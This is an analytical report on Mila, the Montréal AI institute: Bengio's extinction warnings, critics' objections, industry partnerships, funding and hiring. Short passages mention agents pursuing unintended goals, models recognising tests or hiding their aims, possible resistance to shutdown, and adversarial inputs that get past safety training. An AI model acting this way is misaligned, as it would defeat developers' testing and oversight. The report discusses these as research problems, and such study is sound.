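In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio asked why rational colleagues who shared his values disagreed with him so strongly. He thought the answer was partly psychological, in that researchers want to believe their work does good and so find comfort in reassuring arguments. He said he had done this himself. After reading a preprint of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he understood the danger of misalignment intellectually but continued his research as before. When ChatGPT appeared, he first looked for its failures.

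The confession is believable because it does him no credit, but it is a poor rebuttal, since a person's motives for believing that extinction is unlikely have no bearing on whether it is. Bengio saw that this applied to him too, and asked people on both sides to examine the feelings behind their certainty. Richards offered a different explanation, that newly worried researchers had overreacted to their surprise at the latest models. Bengio fits that description, since he cut his forecast so sharply within a few months. But later events supported Bengio more than Richards's explanation would suggest. Richards expected specialised AI services to develop before agentic AI, though he gave no dates, and within three years there were agents capable of breaking into a company.

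The same essay recounts a 1939 disagreement between two physicists. Enrico Fermi saw about a 10 percent possibility of a nuclear chain reaction and thought the conservative course was to play it down, while Leo Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio used the story to argue that scientists should not claim more than they can support, but that decision-makers cannot always wait for that support. This answers critics who say only that extinction is unproven. But Richards and colleagues also said that precautions have drawbacks, and Szilard's attitude doesn't help decide how large a drawback to accept.

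### Who owns AI and who pays for it

Jonathan Durand Folco of Université Saint-Paul in Ottawa and Jonathan Martineau of Concordia University in Montréal set out 20 theses in *Le capital algorithmique*, published in 2023 by the Montréal press Écosociété. Marxist Sociology Blog's *Understanding a new age of algorithmic capital* (2024) describes the book as a theory of how technology and capitalism have developed together over two decades, and of how people might redirect that development towards a more just, democratic and ecological society. In *Des logiques algorithmiques au service du capital et contre la démocratie*, Berthier introduces an interview with the two by summarising their central claim that nobody can understand the growth of algorithms without seeing how capitalism reorganised itself in the same years. Their article *Vers une théorie globale du capitalisme algorithmique* appeared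 in an issue of the journal *Nouveaux Cahiers du socialisme* on the myths and dangers of AI and on resistance to it.

They write about capitalism rather than the extinction debate, but their theory implies an objection to Bengio. He fears that people will lose control of AI, but if the needs of capital already steer the technology, most people have no control to lose. Warnings about a future machine then make the current owners' control of AI look like humanity's control. They also draw attention away from who loses work or bargaining power when a company automates, why a few firms hold the data and the processors, and why taxpayers fund research that those firms use.

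That last question is pointed for Mila, which receives provincial funding and publishes many joint papers with companies. A critic who starts from ownership would ask who benefits from Mila's work before asking whether the institute should study extinction. Such a critic might not be happier if Mila studied extinction more with the same partners.

*Misère de la théorie critique des algorithmes* (Ouellet, 2025), published in the journal *Philosophiques*, is a critical study of Durand Folco and Martineau's book. Its title echoes Marx's polemic against the socialist Pierre-Joseph Proudhon.

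The Logic's *Doom Inc* examines the campaign itself, which it describes as a well-funded global movement to make people fear AI. It reports that the Future of Life Institute emailed a man who had already signed its letter calling for a pause and asked him to sign the extinction statement too. The institute cited the support of Bengio, Hinton and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and called the statement essential to "mainstream and legitimize debate about AI's most severe risks". Organisers evidently used Bengio's reputation to recruit, which is ordinary campaigning and has no bearing on whether the risk is real.

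Bengio agreed with much of the social critique, and it would be unfair to say that he talked about extinction to avoid talking about corporate power. He opened the FAQ by recalling his earlier concern that expertise, power and capital in AI were concentrating in a small, unrepresentative group, disproportionately white men with computer science degrees from the richest countries. In 2024 he compared AI companies to fossil fuel firms, which profit while others bear the harm, and accused the technology lobby of weakening legislation in many countries. He also wanted any international treaty to share the economic benefits of AI with poorer countries and forbid using AI for economic domination.

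Bengio's answer fails on labour. In the FAQ he wrote that everyone should eventually share in the profits from AI, but he did not discuss job losses, wages or working conditions there or in the two later texts. Richards and colleagues at least listed the impact on workers among the problems that deserved more attention. His remedies also rely on the institutions that the social critics distrust. He wants governments to regulate developers, though he observes that lobbyists have weakened earlier attempts. Some of the same governments also fund AI to promote economic growth. In the FAQ he warned that precautions against superhuman AI must not add to an already unfair concentration of power, and suggested placing the most powerful systems with neutral international organisations. Critics who think that capitalism shapes the technology from the start would consider better regulation at the end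 of the process a small change.

### The complaint from business

Several people in Canada's AI industry accused Bengio of slowing the adoption of AI, an outcome that social critics might welcome. Martin Patriquin, The Logic's Québec correspondent, collected their complaints in a December 2025 column, *They say Canada's AI industry has a doom-and-gloom problem* (Patriquin, 2025). Nicole Janssen, co-founder of the Edmonton firm AltaML and a member, like Bengio, of the federal government's AI advisory council, argued that scaremongering had left Canadians knowing less about AI and so using less of it. Benjamin Bergen of the Council of Canadian Innovators said that people without optimism about the future should not work in technology. Rebecca Finlay, who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, valued Bengio's and Hinton's commitment but wondered whether others should lead the discussion of other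 aspects of innovation.

Patriquin plainly admires Bengio but criticized a warning he had heard him give in April 2023, that chatbots could become "as destructive as nuclear bombs" in as little as two years. More than two years later, Patriquin wrote that AI had done awful things, but had not yet caused genocide or nuclear war. Bengio had spoken of what could happen, so the absence of such catastrophes does not refute him. It does count against the shortest of his timescales, and a scientist who tells the public that something could happen within two years should expect people to remember it.

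The evidence that Bengio slowed AI adoption is thin. Patriquin cited a 2025 KPMG survey in which Canada trailed all but a handful of countries in AI training and literacy, and added "coincidence or not". But Bengio and Hinton have audiences all over the world, so their warnings cannot easily explain why Canada does worse than other countries that heard them too. Nobody in the column compared the warnings with other possible causes, such as the size of Canadian firms or how much they invest. Bengio answered that scientists have a duty to warn the public about significant risks in their field, and that safe AI is also trustworthy and reliable, which the industry needs to keep growing. That is reasonable as a general point, but it does not answer the complaint that talk of extinction frightens people away from harmless uses such as scheduling or translation.

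In 2023 the industry's objection had been closer to that of Bengio's colleagues at Mila. Janssen told Snyder that she had at first thought the extinction statement too outlandish to bother with, and that fear deflected attention from finding solutions to the risks. She said the other camp wanted to end AI, which was not Bengio's position that year. LeCun, who debated Bengio in public that June, argued that people would find ways to make AI safe, as they had with every earlier technology. Bengio's best answer came in 2024, when he wrote that those who expect this have not yet shown a method that satisfactorily controls even current general-purpose systems.

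Janssen also told Snyder that a meeting with Chrystia Freeland, then deputy prime minister, which Bengio and Hinton attended, had been less divided than people might expect. Most of those present agreed that AI needed regulation. Québec held its own consultation on the subject in 2023 through the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec, which advises the government on innovation. In its 2024 report, the Conseil recommended that the province adopt a framework law on AI. Such a law could in principle cover both discrimination by existing systems and the dangers Bengio feared, so people could support it without first settling the argument about extinction.

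### Disagreement inside Mila

People at Mila have disagreed about extinction risk publicly and under their own names, but no published account describes a dispute among its professors or managers over whether to reorganise the institute around catastrophic risk. Richards and colleagues wrote about what governments, researchers and the public should prioritise, and did not discuss Mila's hiring or budget.

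Two statements could be misread as evidence of opposition within Mila. In 2024 Bengio wrote that people had asked him to stop talking about catastrophic risks because the subject took up all the attention. He did not say who they were, and nothing connects the request to Mila. Krueger, Bengio's former student, told members of Canada's Parliament that for most of his time in the field the risk of extinction was "a taboo topic" and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. He said he had entered the field hoping that the experts had good reasons not to worry, but found that hardly anyone was thinking about the question. His testimony is first-hand, but it concerns the field as a whole and mostly the years before Bengio changed his mind.

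Bengio thanked Krueger and Pisano, Mila's chief executive, for their comments on his essay about psychology. They may not have endorsed the essay, but the acknowledgement does not suggest that he was at odds with Mila's management. He has also played down the wider division among scientists. According to GZERO Media, he told Taylor Owen in a podcast interview that people overplay it, and that he and LeCun differ about when the danger might arrive. Timing is part of their disagreement, but they also differ over LeCun's confidence that people will make AI safe.

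Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar had told Coutu that they encouraged work on extinction, so they would have had little reason to oppose a group at Mila that studied it alongside the institute's other subjects. But their argument about limited attention and money would have given them good reason to oppose a decision to put that work ahead of everything else.

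## The management's case for a broad institute with industry partners

Valérie Pisano, Mila's chief executive, and Hugo Larochelle, who succeeded Bengio as scientific director in September 2025, present safety as one of several aims and have not argued for putting catastrophic risk first. The other aims are scientific breakthroughs, the adoption of AI by companies, new start-ups, and Canadian sovereignty in AI, meaning the country's ability to develop the technology on its own terms.

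### What Pisano and Larochelle want

When the federal government published a national strategy called *AI for All* in June 2026, Pisano welcomed it in a Mila press release, *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026). She said it reflected Mila's values: scientific excellence, innovation, "ensuring the safety and responsible deployment of AI", and technology that suits the country's languages and cultures. She used "safety" broadly, and the same release praised both LawZero, which works on catastrophic risk, and Mila's partnership on youth online safety with Robust Open Online Safety Tools. Pisano said Canada had the foundations to lead in AI and should carry out the strategy with "an acute sense of urgency".

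Mila's lists of priorities are just as broad. On its website in late 2026, Mila named six strategic priorities: AI and health, responsible AI, environment and energy, AI for science, language and image, and robotics. Its 2025 impact report, *Leading in a New Era*, listed eight areas of impact, including trustworthy models, economic prosperity and global diplomacy. Neither list has a heading for catastrophic risk, although it could fit under trustworthy models, which Mila described as systems that are reliable and safe.

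Pisano, Larochelle and the chairman, Pierre Boivin, opened that impact report by counting the launch of LawZero and Mila's contribution to the first International AI Safety Report among the year's achievements. For the year ahead they promised more help for researchers who want to start companies and more teaching about AI and its role in society, but not more work on catastrophic risk.

In an interview with Hemmadi (2025), *Mila's Hugo Larochelle says academia can do what industry won't*, Larochelle said he wants academics to work on what company laboratories leave out. Many of these laboratories now concentrate on scaling up transformers, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, and turning them into products. Larochelle wants academics to work instead on problems such as training methods that use much less energy and systems that can learn continually. He also wants them to apply AI to health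 and the environment, which may not become big business soon.

He calls much of this "AI and x", where x is another field. With the doctoral student Mélisande Teng and the ecologist Etienne Laliberté, he worked on models that count the trees in drone footage and identify their species. Companies plant forests to store carbon, but the business faces suspicions of fraud, and a trustworthy count could attract more money to honest projects. Laliberté then founded a start-up, Rubisco AI, to sell the technology. The project illustrates the management's case because it produced research, an environmental use and a company.

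Larochelle had opened Google Brain's Montréal office in 2016. He left Google partly because it had become more reluctant to publish its research and to work with universities, which he considered an understandable result of competition. He still credited Google's and Meta's laboratories with bringing researchers to Montréal or keeping them there.

His argument about gaps supports a broad institute, and it agrees with Bengio's complaint that companies neglect health and climate research. It supports work on catastrophic risk equally well, since Bengio and colleagues considered alignment badly neglected, and it seems like the sort of subject universities should take up. But none of the examples in Hemmadi's article concerns alignment or control. Continual learning could make those problems harder, because the results of tests done before release may not hold once the system has learned something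 new. Larochelle's preferences matter more than an ordinary professor's because the scientific director determines who may affiliate with Mila.

### How the industry side works

Partners still get the recruiting help, events and workspace that Mila offered before 2023, and can develop a project with its applied scientists or professors (Mila's *Partnerships*). Recruitment is probably the main attraction. When Maya HTT, a Montréal engineering software company, joined in May 2026, Mila (2026) promised the company "privileged access" to Mila's pool of talent, as well as opportunities for joint research. More than 100 Mila students interned in industry in 2024–25.

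The interns mostly solve practical problems. One worked for the utility Hydro-Québec on forecasting the power supply to substations hours and days ahead, largely from weather data. Another built a text-labelling tool at Druide, a writing software company. Druide credited the tool with a 50 percent gain in productivity and offered the intern a job. Mila chose these testimonials, so they don't show how often placements succeed. Mitacs, a Canadian nonprofit that arranges research internships, has worked with Mila to define such projects and match students to them, especially for smaller companies that cannot easily find or afford this expertise.

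Mila also sells consulting. In 2024–25 it advised more than 40 small and medium-sized Canadian companies with financial support from the National Research Council, a federal agency. It worked with one of them, Densitas of Halifax, on software for breast cancer screening. It is also developing methods to map likely deposits of critical minerals for Natural Resources Canada. Its advisory service on responsible AI looks for unintended harms in clients' products, and has helped the city of Vaudreuil-Dorion deploy chatbots that answer residents' questions.

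Mila opened an Entrepreneurship Lab in 2022 for researchers who want to found companies. Québec's economy ministry accredited it as an incubator in 2025, and by then the start-ups it supported had raised a total of more than $100 million. A newer programme, Impulse, gives Canadian start-ups subsidised help from AI experts on short research and development projects. Mila also runs a four-month, full-time course for scientists who want to start companies.

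The table puts the 2024–25 figures beside those for 2020–21 and 2021–22.

| | Partners | Projects | Start-ups by Mila researchers | Professors | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 84 | 112 completed to date | – | 87 | C$22.9 million |
| 2021–22 | 105 | – | – | 101 | C$31.1 million |
| 2024–25 | 176 (49 new) | 382 in one year, for 227 organisations | 53 (12 new) | 197 | C$57.2 million |

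The two project figures are not comparable because the earlier one is a running total of completed projects, while the later one covers a single year and includes other "engagements". The partner counts are a better guide. Partners roughly doubled over the four years, but professors and income grew a little faster, and the number of partners per professor fell from 0.97 to 0.89. Up to 2025, then, Mila's business side grew no faster than the institute as a whole.

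Mila counts more than 120 partners on its undated partnerships page, including over 30 of its own start-ups. Its online list had just over a hundred logos in late 2026. The total of 176 presumably follows a wider definition of "partner". Several of the listed partners are public bodies, including the Bank of Canada and the City of Montréal.

### Who pays

Mila earns money from contracts with companies and from leasing. Governments provide much of the rest of its funding and pay for a good part of the help it gives companies. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, a public register of federal spending, the department is giving Mila C$28 million between April 2021 and March 2027 for work with businesses, health organisations and nonprofits. The department expects innovations, better-trained employees, organisations more able to use or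 commercialise AI, and economic and social benefits. The wider programme also encourages responsible AI, but catastrophic risk is not among its stated purposes.

Spread evenly, the C$28 million comes to about C$4.7 million a year. Québec's C$21 million over three years from April 2023 adds C$7 million a year, so the two commitments together would have made up a fifth of Mila's income in 2024–25. The department is also contributing C$19.7 million between 2025 and 2029 for a research computing cluster open to researchers and industry.

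In February 2026, a month before its previous grant to Mila was due to run out, Québec announced C$36 million more. If the new grant also covers three years, the province's support will rise from C$7 million to C$12 million a year. According to the government's *Appui à Mila* (2026), it wanted to strengthen the university network in AI, train and attract talent, and help Québec companies develop and adopt the technology. Jean Boulet, the economy minister, called AI a major economic engine and wanted research to lead to innovations in companies, skilled jobs and growth. He and his colleagues hoped to develop industries including aerospace, life sciences, quantum technology, and security and defence.

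Pisano answered in the same terms, saying that Mila was turning research into results faster and that putting people and ethics first made responsible AI a competitive advantage for Québec. Bengio, by then Mila's scientific adviser, appears with her, Larochelle and Boulet in a photograph of the announcement (Mila, 2026). He was evidently willing to support the grant in public, though his presence does not prove that he approved of every aim.

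### The commercial turn of 2025 and 2026

Mila expanded its commercial plans in September 2025. At ALL IN, a Montréal AI conference it co-organises, it announced a C$250 million Sovereign AI Research Hub and a new campus in the LaSalle district with two companies, 5C and Hypertec. The hub is meant to give researchers and start-ups secure access to advanced computing. In a statement reproduced by the trade site TechIntelPro, Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, described the C$250 million as Hypertec's investment, so it does not add to Mila's budget.

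Early in 2026 Mila and Inovia Capital, a Montréal investment firm, launched a fund for what they call venture scientists, researchers able to turn new ideas into companies. By late February they were trying to raise US$100 million, more than twice Mila's annual income, for start-ups rather than for the institute itself. According to BetaKit's *Mila and Inovia launch venture fund*, Solomon said that the federal government would not invest in the fund directly.

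Foreign organisations have also set up laboratories with Mila. The German security company Giesecke+Devrient opened one in Montréal and pledged to spend $80 million in Canada over five years. It will first build tools that detect anomalies in the electronic SIMs that connect devices to mobile networks, according to Biometric Update's *G+D sets up Montreal AI lab with Mila to strengthen EU-Canada collaboration*. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, agreed to open a laboratory inside Mila for joint work on both AI safety and "next-generation machine learning models", Zawya reported.

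Two of Mila's 2026 partnerships were with companies that build large language models. In May, Mila and the Canadian company Cohere announced plans for joint research on how well AI handles Québec French and its cultural context (Mila and Cohere's *Cohere and Mila Partner to Advance Quebec French Language and Cultural Context* (2026)). In July, the American company Anthropic agreed to give Mila's researchers access to its Claude models in return for contact with those researchers and Mila's wider network (Mila (2026)).

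In September Solomon announced that Mila would lead the federal strategy's work on open-source AI, which anyone can typically download, modify and use for free. Mila will begin this work with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Pisano confirmed that she was negotiating new federal money for the work, and Solomon put the amount "in the tens of millions" (BetaKit's *Mila negotiating new federal funding after being tasked with open-source AI file* (2026)).

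BetaKit dates Mila's renewed focus on commercialising research to Larochelle's appointment. He has encouraged it, but he probably inherited much of the plan, since the Entrepreneurship Lab was three years old when he took over and Mila announced the hub within weeks of his arrival.

### Does this conflict with work on catastrophic risk?

There is little reason to think that the commercial work funded by Mila's largest grants takes money from safety research. Ottawa gave its C$28 million for work with outside organisations, and Mila could not simply spend it on alignment. Turning the money down would not have helped the professors who study loss of control. The computing grants help them directly, because they need processors too. Mila's commercial programmes do compete with safety research for the time of its managers, who choose which donors and prospective members to approach.

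Faster adoption is harder to assess. Bengio had called for more AI in health and climate research, and most of the client work Mila describes consists of narrow tools of a similar kind, such as screening software or electricity forecasts. Helping Hydro-Québec predict the load on a substation does not make a rogue AI more likely. But adoption could also contribute to the gradual loss of control that Bengio and colleagues feared, in which organisations hand their decisions over to AI. That risk depends on whether people still make the decisions. Mila helped the airline Nolinor automate its safety reporting in order to assist human investigators. Allia, an agent that Mila is developing with companies, helps families of autistic children complete applications for financial aid, and a family member could presumably check each form.

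Mila has gone further into agentic AI with its industry "community of practice", which planned a November 2026 meeting on developing, governing and deploying reliable and secure agentic systems. Bengio regards AI agents as the most likely source of loss of control. But companies will deploy agents whether or not Mila holds meetings, and they may do it more carefully after talking to its researchers. This defence is weaker for research that makes AI more capable. On 11 September 2026, the day Bengio published his explanation of why agents lie and cheat, Mila announced a partnership with the company Worldmodeldata "to prove scaling law for world models". World models learn to predict how an environment will change, and a scaling law describes how far a model improves with more data or computing power. Such work can help robots avoid accidents, but it can also show developers how to build much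 stronger systems cheaply. Bengio's proposed ethics review board would be the natural body to decide whether to publish it.

The management's policy and Bengio's are most likely to conflict over open-source AI. In 2023 he opposed open publication of the most powerful general systems, and Mila has now accepted a federal task to advance open-source AI. The two positions are compatible as long as Mila works on small models, tests and software tools. Open models also help safety research, since outsiders can examine their inner workings, which they cannot do with a model available only through a company's servers. But Mila would have to choose between the two positions if it were dealing with a general model strong enough to help people make weapons or run cyberattacks.

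### Companies, careers and influence

About half a dozen of Mila's listed partners, including Google, Meta, Anthropic and Cohere, develop large general-purpose models. LawZero is also listed. The partnerships evidently did not stop Bengio from criticising AI companies in public while he was Mila's scientific director. They may affect other members more, because few have his fame or tenure. A doctoral student who hopes for a job at Google has a reason not to criticise it, even if no contract forbids it.

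The terms of the Anthropic arrangement give some reassurance. The company told BetaKit that it would have no control over research directions or findings (*Anthropic commits $10 million to Canadian institutions for AI research*). Larochelle called access to its models "a powerful accelerant" for work at Mila. Each institution is to receive $1 million in Claude credits, which is under 2 percent of Mila's income and too little to give Anthropic much influence. The credits might still create dependence. Rieger's *Which LLMs are secretly Canadian?* reports that Vass Bednar of the Canadian Shield Institute, a think tank, questioned whether credits count as investment. Rieger herself suspected that Anthropic hoped to lock institutions into its product. Simon Smith, an executive at the technology company Klick, noted that Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude to develop competing models. This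 could hinder a Mila group trying to build a safer alternative to today's systems, as Bengio is.

Professors who work for AI companies face a more ordinary conflict of interest. Mila's 2024–25 impact report lists Joelle Pineau as Cohere's AI chief in one place and as a McGill professor and core academic member of Mila in another. When Mila and Cohere announced their collaboration the following May, she spoke for Cohere and Pisano for Mila. The two organisations plan to develop better ways of judging how models handle French in Québec, so Cohere will help design tests that could be applied to its own products. That is a reason for outsiders to check the tests, even if everyone involved behaves well. Tests of French have little to do with catastrophic risk, but a similar arrangement would be much more worrying for tests of whether models can help make a pathogen, or whether they hide their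 aims from their developers.

Mila's income and reputation support things that safety researchers use. In 2024–25 Mila awarded 474 scholarships worth more than $9 million in total, and 42 professors joined. Its ties with industry help it attract students, two-thirds of whom come from outside Canada. Its surplus that year was only C$2.4 million, about 4 percent of income, so it could not easily do without a large funder.

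Pisano's other strong argument is that Mila's economic usefulness gives it political influence. Prime Minister Mark Carney visited Mila in August 2025, and ministers from both governments met its leaders at ALL IN the next month. The federal strategy named both LawZero and Cohere as national champions. Ministers might well have listened to Bengio anyway, as American senators did, so it is hard to say how much Mila's economic usefulness has helped his cause. Mila has not always used its influence on behalf of companies. In March 2025 it advised the United Nations to moderate industry's role in a planned scientific panel on AI.

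Pisano's description of responsible AI as a competitive advantage works well when safety helps sales. A hospital, for example, will buy a screening tool sooner if the tool makes fewer mistakes. Bengio had made much the same point to Patriquin. But Pisano's argument would not justify the measures Bengio considers most important, such as refusing to deploy an agent that nobody can control or withholding a dangerous model, because they cost money and may lose the market to a less careful competitor.

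### What evidence would show a conflict

Nobody has documented a case in which a partner stopped, delayed or altered work on catastrophic risk at Mila. Evidence of one would probably appear first in contracts. Mila describes its professors' joint research with partners as "grounded in open science", but a clause that let a company delay publication, or remove results about its own models, would be direct evidence against that. A record of managers turning down a safety project, or a prospective member, to avoid offending a partner would also be evidence of partners' influence.

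Detecting any influence on careers would require comparing professors who accepted posts at AI companies with colleagues in the same field who did not, and counting how often each group published on dangerous capabilities or supported regulation before and after the appointments. A fall among the company employees would suggest that the posts mattered, although people who already doubted the risks may be more likely to accept such jobs. Mila's yearly income from each AI developer would show whether it was becoming dependent on any of them. It also matters whether Mila or its professors share in the venture fund's profits, because they could then lose money when a regulator holds back a start-up's product.

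Evidence could also point the other way, for example if Mila ended a partnership over a developer's safety record, published damaging findings about a partner's model, or dropped a promising line of research because it was too dangerous. The open-source programme should be an early test, because Mila will have to decide what to release and whether any model is too capable to give away.

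## How far Mila's hiring, projects and funding changed

Mila's hiring, research and funding show some signs of a shift toward catastrophic risk since 2023. Mila has gained a professor whose main subject is human extinction from AI, its members have taken leading roles in Canadian and international work on AI safety, and donors have given nearly $2 million for Bengio's own efforts. But Mila had 197 professors, 1,222 student researchers and 657 research projects in late 2025, so these few prominent changes could have happened while very little changed elsewhere.

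### David Krueger's appointment

Krueger returned to Montréal in 2024 as an assistant professor at the Université de Montréal and a core academic member of Mila. He had trained there from 2013 to 2021 under Bengio and two other professors, then taught at Cambridge. In 2023 he was a research director on the founding team of what is now the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. That year he also initiated the one-sentence statement on extinction that Bengio signed and Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar publicly opposed.

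According to CIFAR's *David Krueger*, he works on reducing the risk of human extinction through technical research, education, governance and advocacy. His technical research examines how AI systems learn and how they come to pursue goals their developers did not intend. A 2022 paper on "goal misgeneralization" that CIFAR lists describes agents that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. Krueger and his co-authors trained an agent in a video game where a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end.

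CIFAR gave Krueger one of its AI chairs in 2025. In its announcement, *Professor David Scott Krueger Appointed Canada CIFAR AI Chair*, Mila said that his work helps to reduce "the existential risks posed by AI", including the risk of human extinction. Mila's management was therefore willing to endorse that aim publicly. In its 2024–25 impact report, Mila counted 14 renewed chairs and only one new one, which was probably Krueger's.

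He also has support from Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropic organisation, for a project on what he calls "semantic test set contamination". Ordinary contamination occurs when test questions leak into a model's training data, so that a high score reflects memory rather than ability. Semantic contamination presumably occurs when a model has learned what a test is about, or what its testers hope to see, without having seen the exact questions. Schmidt Sciences' *David Krueger* describes the problem as unstudied and as a threat to tests of models' abilities and inclinations. The project bears directly on loss of control, because a developer who uses a test that an agent can recognise learns little about whether the agent would resist being shut down.

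Krueger has moved much of his effort into politics. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that wants to stop what it calls the reckless race to superintelligence, and on 7 November he announced that it was hiring. In its appeal for donations, Evitable called for an indefinite pause in AI development, for instance through an international agreement to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Its staff planned to start 2026 with media appearances and message testing, then build coalitions, and finally make the American midterm elections a kind of referendum on continued development. Krueger was then funding Evitable himself, and private donors had tentatively promised about $40,000.

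In its appeal, Krueger's organisation considers most current work in AI safety unlikely to be sufficient if alignment proves hard, or if catastrophe comes by another route, such as people gradually losing their influence. On that view, even a much larger research group at Mila would not be enough. The agreement it proposes would also remove the kind of chips that Mila's researchers compete for. In a September 2026 interview with the Turkish agency Anadolu, published as *Yapay zeka uzmanından "yavaşlamanın" yetmeyeceği, ileri sistemlerin inşasının "durdurulması" gerektiği uyarısı*, Krueger rejected the Anthropic chief executive's proposal to slow development. He called for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium on advanced systems, and thought humanity might have only a few years left to prevent uncontrollable ones.

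Krueger is on leave from the university for 2026 and is not accepting new students. In February 2026 his entry in Mila's directory, *David Scott Krueger*, still listed him as a core academic member and CIFAR chair. A headcount would therefore include him as a full addition to Mila's safety research, though he is adding little to its teaching or supervision this year. His group was already small, with one doctoral student and one collaborating researcher listed in an earlier version of the entry.

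A count of safety specialists based on titles or research topics would miss him, even though he is the clearest case at Mila. He holds a professorship in "responsible AI" from IVADO, a Montréal university consortium, and the directory lists his research topics as deep learning and representation learning.

### The other appointments

Krueger's appointment looks smaller beside Mila's overall growth. Mila took in 42 new professors in 2024–25, which it described as growth of 24 percent. Krueger may not be one of them, because he arrived in 2024, perhaps just before the period began. If he is, he makes up 2.4 percent of the group, though the share working on catastrophic risk could be higher because Mila did not sort the new professors by subject. By comparison, more than 35 of Mila's 87 professors worked on AI for health and the life sciences in 2021, which suggests how many people a priority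 field can involve.

The newest chair appointments suggest a focus on other subjects. On 6 October 2026 Mila announced that five members had become CIFAR chairs. Two of them are apparently David Meger and AJung Moon, the professors named in McGill University's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*. Meger works on robots that can learn and act in forests, oceans and industrial sites. Moon develops methods for judging whether robots and other AI systems are safe before anyone deploys them. Her work is AI safety in the everyday sense, closer to aircraft certification than to preventing extinction, although a good method for testing a whole system would also help prevent loss of control.

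A few other members work on related problems. Gauthier Gidel, whose chair CIFAR renewed when it appointed Krueger, has studied adversarial attacks on language models, which are inputs crafted to get past a model's safety training. Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal wrote two of the papers on CIFAR's list with Krueger and others, one on harms from increasingly agentic systems (2023) and one on whether language models learn to trust more reliable sources (2024). Reihaneh Rabbany of McGill works on detecting deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or videos made with AI. These examples do not show that loss of control or misuse is the main subject of any of the three. Gidel and Rabbany were also at Mila before Bengio changed his mind, so they are not evidence of new recruitment. Maharaj is a new recruit, because although she did her doctorate at Mila, she was teaching at the University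 of Toronto in the spring of 2023 and returned as a professor only afterwards.

A change in Mila's leadership at the same time probably made more appointments like Krueger's less likely. Bengio announced in March 2025 that he would step down as scientific director to spend more time on safety research and international policy. Laurent Charlin stood in from April until Larochelle took over in September. By leaving the post, Bengio gave up the say over who may join Mila and lost his most direct influence over other members' research.

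### What members studied

Three studies from Mila's 2024–25 report illustrate how far its work extends towards catastrophic risk. The nearest is OpenFake, by Rabbany and seven colleagues, because political deepfakes are a form of misuse that can manipulate people on a mass scale. Deepfake detectors usually learn from examples labelled real or fake. A detector trained on fakes from old image generators learns the traces those generators leave and misses fakes from newer ones. The team assembled a large set of politically relevant examples, including the output of current generators, and used it to train and compare detectors. According to Mila, which did not give the margin, detectors trained on this set did significantly better than those trained on earlier collections. The result is plausible but will date quickly. Mila itself concluded that detection works only if researchers keep updating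 the examples.

Praneet Suresh, Danilo Bzdok and three colleagues studied hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Companies mostly try to filter a model's inputs and outputs, whereas this study examined what happens inside the model. When the models received degraded or meaningless inputs, internal "concept units" still became active, as if the models were supplying a meaning that was not there. Finding and neutralising these units could stop a false answer before it reaches the user. The study concerns everyday reliability, and Mila recommended it to companies that build products on language models. But reading a model's inner workings is also on Bengio and colleagues' list of problems, because outputs alone may not reveal what a system is doing. It's unclear how well the method would carry over to a model that conceals a plan, which is much harder to study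 than one that invents structure in noise.

Moon, Shalaleh Rismani and two others reviewed nearly 800 measures that researchers have proposed for the social and ethical effects of AI. They sorted the measures under 11 ethical principles and matched each to a part of an AI system and to the harm it might detect. Most concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and most examined only the model or its output. Few dealt with how the parts of a system interact or how a harm comes about step by step. The study is about responsible AI, but this gap also matters for agents, which can do damage through a series of actions that each look harmless. A measure applied to single outputs would not catch such damage.

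Of the three, only OpenFake fits this report's definition of misuse, and none is about loss of control. The table applies the same test to more items, counting those whose main subject, judging by Mila's description or headline, is loss of control or serious misuse.

| | Items | Mainly about loss of control or misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Research projects featured in Mila's 2024–25 report | 7 | 1 (OpenFake) |
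| Governance activities featured in the same report | 11 | 3 (LawZero, the International AI Safety Report, Bengio's visit to the Vatican) |
| News headlines, 26 August to 6 October 2026 | 7 | 0 |

Of the other six research projects, two were on health and two on the environment. The remaining two were the study of hallucinations and the review of ethical measures. Some of the news items announced partnerships with Mozilla, a German research centre and a brain-computer interface company. No item mentioned the C$300 million that LawZero won from Canada and Germany on 16 September, which The Straits Times reported. LawZero is a separate organisation, though, and makes its own announcements.

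The numbers are very small, and Mila's communications staff chose what to feature, so the table is better evidence of what the institute wants to be known for than of what its professors work on. The most informative row is the middle one, where all three safety items centre on Bengio.

Counting by keyword would have been less accurate. For example, one of Mila's applied projects is called "AI Alignment for Inclusion", but judging by its name it concerns diversity, not the alignment problem Bengio described to the Senate. In June 2026, Larochelle cited the AI Safety Studio as Mila's own contribution to safety. The studio's first project protects chatbot users in psychological distress.

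### Work on governance

Mila has a stronger claim to have changed in its policy work. It is best known there for its association with the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI written for governments. Mila wrote in one part of its annual report that it had contributed to the first edition, and in another that it had helped international governance by chairing it. Bengio was the chair, and about 100 international experts wrote the text, so Mila's part was mainly to be the chair's home institution. He was still Mila's scientific director when the first edition appeared in January 2025. By the second edition, in February 2026, he was its scientific adviser, and the chair's own office published the announcement from Montréal.

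The report is broader than Bengio's campaign. The first edition divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society, including lost jobs, weaker privacy and environmental damage. International AI Safety Report's *L'édition 2026 du rapport international sur la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) summarises the second, which had an advisory committee from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It notes that an AI agent finished among the top 5 percent of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025. Several companies strengthened the safeguards on new models that year, because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The summary also covers fraud and sexual deepfakes, which already harm people. Policymakers who share the priorities of Richards and colleagues would find much in it that is relevant to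 them.

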